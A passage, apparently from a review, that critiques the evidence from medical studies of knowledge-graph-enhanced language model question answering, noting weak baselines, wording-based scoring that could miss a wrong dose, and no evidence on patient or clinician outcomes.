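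Other medical studies give weaker evidence about graphs. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* reports an average accuracy score of 3.05 with a graph and 2.02 for the language model alone, over 80 questions. This shows that giving the model relevant facts helps, but text retrieval might have supplied them equally well. *GraphRAG-Enabled Local Large Language Model for Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* describes a proof of concept and scores it largely by how closely its answers match reference texts in wording and meaning, so an answer with one wrong dose could still score highly.

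All three studies tested written answers. They provide no evidence that a graph helps patients recover or saves clinicians time, and they don't show whether one would help a lawyer searching case files or an employee searching company records.
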